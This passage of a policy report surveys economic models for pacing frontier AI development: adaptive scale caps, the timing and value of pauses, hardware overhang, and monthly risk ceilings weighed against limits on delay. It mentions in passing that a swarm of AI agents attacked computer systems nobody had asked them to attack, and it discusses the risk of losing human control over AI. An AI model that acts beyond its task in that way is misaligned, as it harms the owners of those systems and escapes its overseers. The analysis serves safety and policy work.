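In the first paper, information arrives only as the technology grows, as in Gans's main model. The 2026 paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo also lets information arrive as time passes, as in Acemoglu and Lensman. The developer now chooses a scale for each period, which can't be lower than the previous one, and what it knows depends on both the scale and the date. Some side effects may appear only when the scale is large and several years have passed.

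An adaptive speed limit caps the developer's scale in each period. The developer pays nothing if it stays at or below the cap and faces a prohibitive penalty if it exceeds it. The regulator sets the caps to follow the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information, so the caps change as that information changes.

In a three-year example, scale can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. A safe technology brings society $10 billion, $20 billion or $30 billion a year at scales 1, 2 and 3. A harmful one costs it $10 billion, $30 billion or $60 billion a year. The technology initially has a 40 percent chance of being harmful, and the developer bears a tenth of any damage. If a harmful technology is in use, the public has a 60 percent chance of knowing by the second year and an 80 percent chance by the third. There is no discounting.

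| Year | Chance of harm if there has been no bad news | Cap if there has been no bad news | Cap if bad news has just arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1 | – |
| 2 | 21% | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 12% | 3 | 2 |

After bad news, the cap stays at the scale already reached, because the developer can't go back. These caps give society an expected gain of $15.2 billion over the three years, compared with $6 billion under a permanent cap of 1 and zero under a permanent cap of 2. Without any cap, the developer would go straight to a scale of 3, and society's expected loss would be $18 billion.

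### Why the guarantee holds

By Theorem 1, no other rule has a better worst case, whether or not the regulator knows the developer's preferences. One half of the proof is that the developer might have no private information, in which case no rule can do better than the regulator's own best path. So in the example, no rule can guarantee more than $15.2 billion.

The other half shows that private information can only help society under the speed limit. In the example, staying at 1 instead of moving to 2 saves society $20 billion a year if the technology is harmful and costs it $10 billion if it is safe. The developer would save only $2 billion in the harmful case and lose the same $10 billion in the safe one. Looking at one year alone, the developer holds back only if it is at least 83 percent sure of harm, while society would want it to hold back at 33 percent. So if the developer stops short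 of the cap, society would want it to stop too, and if it goes up to the cap, society gets the same outcome as on the regulator's own path.

In general, for a lower scale l and a higher scale m, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that

V(l) − E[V(m)] ≥ (U(l) − E[U(m)])/g′(0),

where g′(0) is the developer's payoff from a very small gain, per dollar of gain to society. If the developer expects to benefit from the lower scale, so does society. But a developer may also hold back because it expects important news next year. Most of the proof extends the inequality to this case, working backwards from the last period.

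Suppose the developer's private tests at the start of the second year find half of the harmful technologies that the public has missed. The developer would keep those at scale 1, and society's expected gain would rise from $15.2 billion to $19.6 billion.

### Will the regulator keep to the rule?

A developer might stop early, hoping the regulator will offer it better terms to resume. The regulator might also regret its rule once the technology has grown. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if the regulator can never replace the rest of it with something that does at least as well against every possible developer and better against some. Raising the cap after good public news doesn't break the rule, because the rule provides for it.

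If there are finitely many possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that achieves the guarantee for every kind of learning and preference, ignoring payments that don't affect the developer's choices (Theorem 2). Any other rule with this guarantee must have the same caps, and the developer must never expect to pay more for scaling up to the cap than for stopping earlier. The only real alternatives therefore reward the developer for scaling up.

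In the example, the regulator could promise $5 billion for reaching scale 2 in the second year. Even a developer certain of harm would then go ahead, because the extra damage would cost it only $4 billion over the two remaining years. Once the second year came, the regulator would do better to cancel the reward. The proof removes such rewards one at a time, starting from the last period.

The regulator has no such reason to abandon the speed limit. If the developer stops early, the regulator can infer that stopping is better for society. If the developer reaches the limit and wants to continue, the regulator can't tell well-founded confidence from weak optimism, so it has a reason to keep the limit in place.

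Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge in the first paper that this is a weak form of commitment. It rules out only changes that could never produce a worse outcome. A regulator that thought most developers were well informed might still expect to gain from raising the cap, and a new government with different priorities could also change it.

### Slower growth as time for safety work

Delay can also give researchers and lawmakers time to make the technology safer. In an extension of the model, a harmful technology becomes safe at a rate λ(l, t), which stays the same or falls as scale increases because harm may be harder to fix at larger scales. Koh and Sanguanmoo report that both theorems still hold once the regulator's best path accounts for this rate, though they don't give a separate proof.

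In the three-year example, staying at scale 1 for a second year and then moving to 3 would reduce society's expected gain from $15.2 billion to $14 billion. The longer wait would be worthwhile if it allowed safety improvements worth more than $1.2 billion. The rate in the extension doesn't depend on how much anyone spends on safety, so the model can't show whether developers would use the time well.

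### What the guarantee does not cover

The speed limit protects society whatever the developer knows or wants, but to set it correctly, the regulator has to know the payoffs, the initial odds and how its own evidence will arrive. In the first example, the regulator set a cap of 10 because it put the chance of safety at 50 percent. If the true chance were 30 percent, society would expect to lose $0.5 billion under that cap, while a cap of about 4 would have brought a small gain.

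The regulator must also be able to observe scale and enforce the cap. If it measured scale in compute and the developer learned to get twice as much from each unit, a cap of 10 would allow an effective scale of 20, and the $2.5 billion expected gain would disappear. If efficiency tripled, a weakly optimistic developer could reach an effective scale of 30, and society's expected loss would be $5 billion. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how officials would monitor the limits and who should set them.

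The speed limit caps how large the technology may be at each date, not how fast it may grow. A developer that stayed at scale 1 for two years could jump to scale 3 in the third. This is harmless in the model because what a developer knows depends on the current scale and date, not on how long the technology has been at that scale. Outside the model, people may need months of use at a new scale to notice problems, which is a reason to limit the size of each step too.

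The model also has only one developer. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest treating an industry in a race as a single, more reckless company. But a regulator would still have to decide how to divide a cap between rivals and what to do about a developer in another country.

A regulator could also reject the worst-case standard, which Kang uses too. In the first example, the cap gives up $45 billion of expected gain if the developer learns the truth before starting. Suppose the developer is either fully informed in this way or weakly optimistic. A regulator that goes by expected payoffs would prefer the tax to the cap if it thought the chance of a fully informed developer was at least slightly more than one in four, and would prefer even no regulation to the cap if it put that chance above 49 percent. Koh and Sanguanmoo doubt that the worst case is often a good guide to policy, but they defend it here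 because weak optimism is a natural way for developers to learn and can cause large losses. Neither paper tries to estimate how likely weak optimism is among AI developers.

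## Pausing development: safety gained, exposure while waiting and faster catch-up

A speed limit gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but this helps only if they can use the time well. Amodei argues that they now can. He saw little point in the pause that campaigners called for in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later systems. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. He was persuaded to call for a slowdown because AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors and because, in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had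 asked them to attack.

### Pauses at AI companies in 2026

OpenAI paused training on its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it added safeguards. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in September OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

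On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to the company, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), it wanted to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and was not reacting to an incident. The delay isn't a pause in AI research, which Amodei (2026) still calls "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

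The delay may have gained very little time because the company's other research continued. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. He expects a longer delay from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. He projects that if this rule lasted throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

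Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check the dates of the delay, because only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start. The post adds that the company's October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger believes that Anthropic did postpone something.

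### State hazard and step hazard

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University (not to be confused with Joshua Gans), has built a model that puts a value on each month of delay. His paper, dated November 2026, is a preprint. In the model, a lab divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability F runs from 0, when AI can do all software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its hazard each month is

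[h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]e^(−S).

The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, the monthly danger of having a model of capability F in the world. The second is the step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It is k(F) per unit of capability gained, so multiplying k(F) by Ḟ, the speed of progress, gives the danger per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards, for the current model and every later one.

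Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab takes four months to cross the next stretch of capability. The state hazard is 0.02 a month and the step hazard is 0.05 for the whole stretch, so the cumulative hazard is 0.13. At half speed the lab takes eight months and the cumulative hazard rises to 0.21, because the state hazard accumulates for four more months while the step hazard stays the same. Slowing down therefore increases the risk in this example unless people learn something useful in the extra time.

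### Where the numbers come from

Gan takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments. At full speed, raising capability from F = 0 to F = 1 takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, or a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Gan himself assumes that the lab spends half of its compute on capability research and 5 percent on safety, that compute doubles every six months, and that state and step hazard are equally large at full speed. Progress is slow for a year and then very fast. The lab covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, which account for three quarters of the danger.

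Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, so Gan infers it from another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that a regime in which outside assessors cap each company's risk would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan treats this regime as if it were a 12-month pause at the start and picks the safety productivity that lowers the chance from 75 to exactly 40 percent, so the size of that fall is an assumption of the model rather than a result. The productivity he gets is 0.086 a month, which means that a month of research at the usual effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

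### What a month is worth

Consider a lab that stops capability research for a month and then carries on exactly as it would have done. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead of it, m the safety knowledge it gains in the month, and w the hazard of standing still, which is the current model's state hazard. The new knowledge lowers all later hazard by a fraction of about m, which saves mA. The month of waiting costs w. The value of the month, in cumulative hazard avoided, is therefore

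mA − w.

For the first month, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. A one-month pause then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, as in the report's first example, this reduction is worth about $3 trillion.

Gan notes that two earlier papers, Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) and Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), also weigh safety gains against exposure. Gan adds the choice of how much compute to devote to safety during the pause. The table applies his formulas to pauses that start at different times. The last column shows how much the lab would have to learn in a month for waiting to break even. Gan assumes it learns 0.086.

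| Start of pause | Hazard still ahead (A) | Saved by learning (mA) | Cost of standing still (w) | Value of the month | Break-even m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | +0.117 | 0.002 |
| Month 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | +0.088 | 0.014 |
| Month 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | +0.039 | 0.049 |
| Month 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 0.277 |

The value of waiting turns negative at month 15.9. By then the lab already has a dangerous model, and less of the danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. The lab's use of compute during the pause shifts this date slightly. If it moves its capability researchers' compute to safety, it learns 2.16 times as fast, the opening month is worth 0.255 and the value stays positive until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, it learns half as fast as usual and the value turns negative at month 14.8.

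These dates stay the same if the overall risk is lower, because A and w shrink in the same proportion. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10 percent instead of 75, and safety research were as productive as before, a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance to about 4 percent.

Safety productivity matters much more. A one-month pause at the start reduces risk even if safety research is only a fiftieth as productive as Gan assumes, but the reduction may be tiny. At a tenth of the assumed productivity, a year's pause reduces risk no more than a one-month pause does in the table. This largely explains why Amodei hopes for a year or two while Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. By Gan's formula, a five-year pause at the start would leave a risk of about 3 percent at the assumed productivity and about 61 percent at a tenth of it.

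The formula also gives a rough estimate of the effect of Anthropic's delay on risk. If the whole frontier stopped capability research for six weeks at the start of Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe would fall by about 4 percentage points. A delay of two or three days would lower it by about a quarter of a point. Both figures treat the frontier as a single lab, so they ignore rivals who continue their research.

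### When a later pause is better

Many people who favour a pause would rather save it for later. The blog post *ai pause the case for asap* lists their usual reasons and finds them all questionable. They argue that a later pause would let researchers use more advanced AI in their safety work, and that society may tolerate only a few months of pause, which shouldn't be wasted. They also argue that the public might turn against safety measures if nothing bad seems to be happening, and that today's models aren't dangerous yet.

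Gan can test the first two reasons with his model because he fixes the pause at 12 months and varies only when it starts. As AI models improve, he lets safety research become up to three times as productive, as Bostrom's model also allows. He also lets half of any knowledge become useless by the end, since a method that works on today's models may fail on very different ones. During the pause, the lab moves its capability compute to safety, and afterwards it follows the full-speed path a year late.

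| Safety productivity at the end | Knowledge that lasts from start to end | Best start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

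Better research tools alone don't justify delaying a pause. Capability rises so slowly at first that safety research would be only about 22 percent more productive by month 9.2, and the lab would go without the extra protection until then. An immediate pause already cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent, leaving little for better research to remove. When knowledge also goes out of date, an early pause removes less of the risk. Waiting until month 9.2 then gives the final model about 39 percent more protection, because the research is more productive and less of it is outdated.

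Even so, the nine-month wait in the last row lowers the risk by only 3 more percentage points. By the same formula, starting the pause at month 17, about eight months too late, would cut the risk by less than 10 points instead of 48. Someone who expects productivity to rise and knowledge to fade, but is unsure how fast AI will progress, therefore has good reason to pause early.

The best date to start a pause also depends on the assumed speed of progress. When Gan lengthens the full-speed period from 18 to 36 months, an immediate pause remains best if productivity is constant and knowledge lasts. But if half the knowledge fades, the best start moves from month 2.1 to month 21.3.

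### Catching up after a pause

So far we have assumed that the lab resumes at its old speed after a pause. In practice, companies might keep buying chips during the pause and use them all when it ends, which would allow unusually fast progress. This build-up of compute is called a hardware overhang. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project and Bostrom both warn of it.

To isolate the effect, Gan assumes that safety research yields no knowledge. If compute also stayed constant, a 12-month pause at the start would add 12 months of the first model's state hazard, or 0.028, and raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 75.7 percent. But compute quadruples in a year, and research speed in Gan's model rises with the square root of compute, so the lab resumes at twice its earlier speed. Compared with a lab that never paused, it is still 35 percent faster at the end and finishes only 5.2 months later.

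The pause moves the waiting to a time when the model is fairly harmless. The faster lab then spends less time with each dangerous model, which reduces state hazard by 0.201. Step hazard doesn't change, because the lab takes the same steps. Overall, cumulative hazard falls by 0.173 and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, even though nobody has learned anything.

The later a pause starts, the more dangerous the model the lab has while it waits. The exposure added by waiting therefore grows quickly with the starting date, while the exposure avoided through faster catch-up changes little. The two are equal for a pause that starts at month 12.8. For one that starts at month 15, Gan's formula gives 0.616 for the exposure added and 0.246 for the exposure avoided, so the chance of catastrophe rises to about 83 percent.

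All this assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed, so that moving twice as fast doubles the danger per month but halves the number of months. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, distinguishes risk that comes with the passage of time from risk that comes with progress. Gan cites it for the warning that a faster catch-up could add risk if hazard rises more steeply than speed, as it plausibly would if people make more mistakes when they hurry. Suppose step hazard rose with the square of speed, with the full-speed risk still at 75 percent. The catch-up after an early pause would then add about 0.29 of step hazard, more than cancelling the benefit of the pause, and raise the chance of catastrophe to about 78 percent.

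When safety research does work, racing to catch up after a pause also adds risk, because it leaves fewer months for learning before the most dangerous models arrive. Gan's 12-month pause with extra safety research leaves a 15 percent risk if the lab resumes at its old pace. A similar pause that starts six weeks later leaves a 20 percent risk if the lab puts the usual share of its larger compute stock into capability research.

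A steady slowdown adds time at every level of capability, including the most dangerous, so it lacks the advantage of an early pause. Gan simulates a rule that reduces capability research to 7.7 percent of compute and stretches the 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that makes labs do their research with 21-month-old models raises it by 16.8 points, because it delays progress most near the end. The waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to require works in a similar way but would last only 60 to 90 days. Such rules perform better when safety research achieves more. Across ten versions of the safety technology, the old-model rule does anything from raising risk by 12 points to lowering it by 36, while the pause with extra safety research always lowers risk, by 21 to 68 points.

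In all of these cases, capability research stops during the pause. A machine-learning engineer commenting on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, doubts that it would, because the field has more ideas than compute to test them. Researchers who couldn't train new models would spend the time finding more efficient designs, and labs would then resume with better methods as well as more chips.

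### Hanson's objections and the cost of delay

Hanson's case against a pause starts from the view, quoted by commenters on Overcoming Bias, that there is "little reason to think we are close to dramatic gains" in controlling AI. In Gan's formula, an early pause reduces risk even without dramatic gains, but only slightly. One commenter replies that extra time would help even without new insights, because haste makes companies careless with the safety methods they already have. He expects nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to come from foolish mistakes. If he is right, the same carelessness would make a hurried catch-up after a pause more dangerous.

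Hanson also doubts that a pause would end. Another commenter quotes him on Overcoming Bias as writing that societies have "typically just blocked change indefinitely". Gan assumes that the pause ends on schedule, but the formula mA − w does not determine when it should end. Each month of learning lowers the hazard ahead and the hazard while waiting in the same proportion, so if a month's pause is worthwhile at the start, another is still worthwhile ten years later. The only reason to end the pause is the benefit lost by going without better AI, which the formula omits. Bostrom's paper is about people who are already alive. During a long delay, some of them would die of illnesses that advanced AI might have cured.

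In a comment that appears to be his, Hanson says that AIs are unlikely to kill all humans soon, and that he highly values a successful AI civilization even if it has no humans. If the probability is that low, each month of pause still improves safety, but by less, so the losses from delay are more likely to outweigh the benefit. His second view is a moral judgement about how bad the catastrophe would be, and many people who accept his economics would reject that judgement.

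A post on the Effective Altruism Forum adds a pause to Jones's model of growth and extinction risk. The economy grows by 30 percent a year while AI is running and by 2 percent otherwise. Running AI carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, and a six-month pause lowers this to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most cases the pause does more harm than good, because it delays the growth. It helps only if extra consumption stays valuable as people get richer, and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. The effects range from a loss of about 0.4 percent of the value of the future to a gain of 3.27 percent.

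These results are less favourable to a pause than Gan's, largely because the post assumes much less learning. In the post, a six-month pause removes 5 or 10 percent of the annual risk, while in Gan's scenario six months of ordinary safety research removes about 40 percent of later hazard, and neither figure comes from data.

The post also calculates how long the best pause would be if annual risk fell by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. It originally found that most cases justified no pause, with exceptions that included pauses of 5 and 13 years. The author added a correction in August 2025 because the code had settled on solutions that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. New code finds that a pause is optimal in some cases. The original table is still in the post, but its pause lengths are unreliable, as is the finding that most cases justify no pause.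 The correction doesn't affect the six-month results.

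## A cap on monthly risk combined with a limit on delay

A rule that stops capability research restricts what developers do without setting a limit on the risk. A regulator could instead limit the risk and let developers decide how to stay within the limit. The AI Futures Project proposed both kinds of rule on 5 August 2026. About a week earlier, employees of AI companies had asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* to support work on the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Gan works out what happens if a government promises to limit both the monthly risk and the delay.

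### Four rules and what officials would have to observe

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four options, which they call tentative.

| Rule | Example | What officials would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves a model |
| Minimum compute shares | 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research | What each company uses its compute for, and whether it publishes its safety work |
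| Lag on research models | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which model did the work, and whether the work counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | At most a 1 percent risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

They would start with the pause, which needs little preparation, and move towards rules that are better but harder to run. They would use either the compute shares or the lag, not both.

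The example shares leave 5 percent of compute for capability research. A company could cheat by labeling more of its capability research "safety", so Lifland and colleagues would require it to publish the code and results of its safety work, with a few exceptions. It would then have to share the results of any capability research it mislabeled with its rivals, after funding all of it. But a company that must publish its experiments may keep its best code out of them, making the safety research less relevant to its real models. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it once the publication rules worked.

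A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog points out that it is hard to say when a model's training ends, so the lag is not as simple as it looks.

Lifland and colleagues thought the risk ceiling would be the best of the four if a government could run it well, because it rewards anything that makes AI safer, such as switching to a safer but less efficient design or withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. The 1 percent comes from the example that Gan also used, in which such a ceiling cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent. A 40 percent chance is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which is about 1 percent a month for each of three companies if development takes 18 months. If it takes 30 months, the average has to be below 0.6 percent to keep the total risk at 40 percent. Even 1 percent a month is very lenient compared with other industries. Lifland and colleagues mention that US aviation rules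 allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1 percent a month is nearly 14,000 times that rate.

The think tank IFP proposes a more conditional version of pacing. Officials would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research could be dangerous and at what point. A company would face incentives to move resources to serving customers or to safety only if it crossed one of these thresholds.

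### Why the two promises can conflict

The limit on delay comes from international rivalry. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. Gan therefore requires that no level of capability arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The limit applies at every stage because a rival could overtake a lab that fell behind early, even if the lab planned to catch up later.

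He caps the catastrophe hazard for the whole industry at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. He sets the cap so that a lab that slows down just enough to stay within it finishes exactly a year late.

That calculation uses the safety productivity that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments. If true productivity is lower, the lab needs more time to make its strongest models safe enough to meet the cap on monthly risk, and it may exceed the limit on delay. A government that has promised both limits would then have to break one. It can guarantee both only if they are compatible at every level of productivity it can't rule out.

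### The minimum time

The minimum time depends on how dangerous the final AI model is. With no safety knowledge, merely having that model would carry a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to cut the hazard by that factor. In Gan's model, the knowledge needed is the factor's natural logarithm, 4.05, which is enough to halve the hazard 5.8 times.

A lab learns fastest when it uses all its compute for safety research. That is 20 times the usual 5 percent share, but extra compute has diminishing returns, so the lab learns only 2.74 times as fast as usual. It gains 0.236 units of knowledge a month, so gaining 4.05 units takes at least 17.2 months.

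In general, for a final state hazard h, a ceiling c and a maximum monthly gain in knowledge m, development must take at least

ln(h/c)/(am)

months, where a is the true safety productivity as a fraction of the fitted value. Full-speed development takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, so 30 months are available. When a falls below 17.2/30, or 0.57, the minimum exceeds 30 months and no rule can keep both promises. Changing the order of research, or pausing at a better moment, can't help, because the lab needs the knowledge before it has the final model and can't produce it any faster.

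The last column of the table gives the lowest ceiling that the same formula doesn't rule out if the government keeps the one-year deadline.

| Safety productivity (fitted value = 1) | Minimum development time | Lowest possible ceiling with 30 months available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2 months | 0.002 a month |
| 0.75 | 22.9 months | 0.014 a month |
| 0.57 | 30 months | 0.049 a month |
| 0.5 | 34.4 months | 0.082 a month |
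| 0.25 | 68.7 months | 0.48 a month |

Halving the ceiling on monthly risk adds 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, because the hazard must halve once more. Halving safety productivity doubles the entire time needed to reach the ceiling, which adds 17.2 months. A better estimate of safety productivity is therefore more useful to a regulator deciding what it can promise than a similar improvement in the estimate of the danger.

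Keeping both promises requires a productivity of at least 0.66 with a lead of eight months, but only 0.22 if an international agreement allowed five years of delay. Lifland wants a slowdown of many years and concludes that it probably requires cooperation with China, because the American lead is much shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the lead allowed.

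### Learning first, then developing as usual

The minimum assumes that every chip is used for safety research for the whole period, which would leave none for development. Gan therefore looks for a plan that a lab could carry out. In this plan, all compute goes to safety research for the first 12 months, and the lab then follows the normal 18-month development path, a year late.

The plan works because compute keeps growing. It quadruples in the first year, so development at its normal speed, which once took half of the lab's compute, now takes an eighth and leaves seven eighths for safety research. At the fitted productivity, the lab would gain 2.83 units of safety knowledge in the first year and 4.02 in the next 18 months, or about 6.84 in total.

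The plan needs 4.74, more than the 4.05 in the minimum-time calculation. A lab developing at normal speed faces both the state hazard of the final model and an equally large step hazard as it completes that model, so it has to halve the hazard once more. Dividing 4.74 by 6.84 gives 0.69, and at any productivity above that, the plan meets both the monthly risk cap and the delay limit. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has neither found a plan that works nor proved that none exists.

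At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent for full-speed development at the fitted productivity. The plan is also much stricter than the immediate pause described earlier, which left a 15 percent chance and would exceed the monthly cap because the hazard would reach about 0.13 a month at the end.

Because of the extra safety, customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. That loss is about 1.8 times the value they would have received in the first two years at full speed. The percentage is low only because services at full speed would be worth 13.65 times as much over five years as over two.

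A regulator with better evidence of safety productivity could choose a cheaper plan.

| Plan | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Chance of catastrophe at the fitted productivity | Five-year services lost | Two-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% | All |
| Learn for 12 months, then put the usual 5 percent into safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% | About half |
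| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40 percent into safety | 1 | 8% | 4.1% | About half |

If a regulator can rule out productivity below the fitted value, the last plan is the cheapest of its kind. It has no margin for error, because the hazard reaches the ceiling just as the lab finishes the final model. The middle plan exceeds the ceiling unless safety research is 8 percent more productive than Gan estimates.

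These results depend heavily on early safety research still protecting much stronger models. If half of that research became useless by the end, the most cautious plan would need a productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69, so a regulator relying on the fitted value could no longer promise to meet both the risk cap and the delay limit this way. If AI progress were slower, with full-speed development taking 36 months, the plan would work with a productivity as low as 0.59, but customers would get nothing for four years and lose 43 percent of five-year services.

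### Fixed risk or fixed dates

The choice between a risk ceiling and fixed compute shares resembles Weitzman's choice between taxes and caps. If safety research goes worse than expected, a risk ceiling holds the monthly hazard fixed and delays capability growth, while fixed compute shares keep capability growth on schedule at a higher risk.

The table compares a ceiling with compute shares of 7.7 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety. The lab meets the ceiling by slowing down and moving the freed compute to safety research, not by learning first. In every row, Gan adjusts the danger of the models so that full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk.

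| Safety productivity | Delay under the ceiling | Risk under the ceiling | Delay under fixed shares | Risk under fixed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 64% | 12 months | 16% |
| 0.5 | 25 months | 82% | 12 months | 40% |
| 0.25 | 52 months | 95% | 12 months | 60% |
| 0 | Never finishes | – | 12 months | 80% |

A ceiling can raise the total risk because it limits the hazard in each month but not the number of months. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, the lab spends years just below the ceiling. The result also depends on how Gan varies productivity. If the models stay as dangerous as before and only the productivity of safety research is halved, the full-speed risk rises to 93.5 percent. The ceiling then lowers it to 88.1 percent, but the lab finishes 33 months late.

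Fixed shares can also backfire. If safety research achieves nothing, they raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and the lag on research models raises it by 16.8 points. Moving compute from customers to safety without slowing capability research would do no harm in that case, and it lowers the risk by 29 points at the fitted productivity of safety research.

Lifland and colleagues expected a good risk ceiling to outperform fixed shares. They argued that fixed shares add most of their time while models are fairly weak, but time is most valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. Gan tested this by adjusting both rules to use one year of delay under ten sets of assumptions about safety research and later danger. The ceiling did slightly better in two cases, one where safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve and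 another where it grows with compute. Fixed shares did better in the other eight. They lowered the risk in all ten cases, by 15 to 71 points, while the ceiling's effect ranged from raising it by 24 points to lowering it by 74.

A lab that slows down in this way leaves a risk of 64 percent at the fitted productivity, while one that learns first leaves 2 percent under the same ceiling and deadline. How a lab complies therefore affects the risk more than the two limits do. To get the risk down to 2 percent, a regulator would have to require the learning period or set a ceiling so strict that labs could not meet it without one.

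### What the ceiling guarantees, and who would measure it

If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be

1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30),

or 77 percent. The guarantee is therefore slightly weaker than the 75 percent risk of no regulation, even though Gan's learn-first plans do far better. A budget for cumulative hazard would limit the total directly. To hold the risk to 40 percent over 30 months, the average hazard could be no more than 0.017 a month. If the regulator made that the monthly ceiling, the formula would rule out both promises below a productivity of 0.72 instead of 0.57.

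This policy depends on measuring the hazard, which nobody can do yet. Lifland and colleagues would average the estimates of several outside assessors, but they acknowledge that companies would press the assessors for lenient judgements and that a hostile government could use the subjective rule to punish a company it disliked. Assessors who look only at the coming months may also give companies little credit for long-term safety research.

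Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, on the same blog, goes further and argues against requiring a company to convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model that is capable enough to be dangerous, so he expects auditors to rely on unprincipled judgement and approve dangerous models under pressure. He also argues that waiting for auditors to object may leave too little time to stop, and that a company can create danger without deploying anything, for example if someone steals its methods.

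A regulator that feared assessors might understate the hazard tenfold could divide the ceiling by ten. The minimum time at the fitted productivity would then rise from 17.2 to 27 months, which still meets the deadline, but the deadline would be missed if productivity were below 0.9 of the fitted value. A lower ceiling can't protect against a danger that assessors overlook altogether.

Learning first also requires officials to distinguish safety research from capability research for a whole year in which a company claims to be doing only safety research. If a fifth of the safety compute in fact improved capability, a possibility Gan simulates, capability would still advance at more than 60 percent of its normal speed with all compute officially devoted to safety. The publication rule is meant to discourage companies from passing off capability research as safety research, but a company might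 accept sharing its discoveries if it could otherwise make none.

The main advantage of fixed compute shares is probably that they need less judgement, but officials would still need to see inside the companies. Jurkovic (2026) says in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that outside groups should now be laying the technical foundations for a pause, including assessments of compute allocation, AI progress and the automation of AI research. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's blog add that the evaluation group METR's access to Anthropic, the deepest any outside group has had so far, is voluntary, so a company could withdraw such access as soon as an audit threatened to delay its training. They contrast this with banking, where examiners have a legal right of access.

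## Slowing down when developers compete

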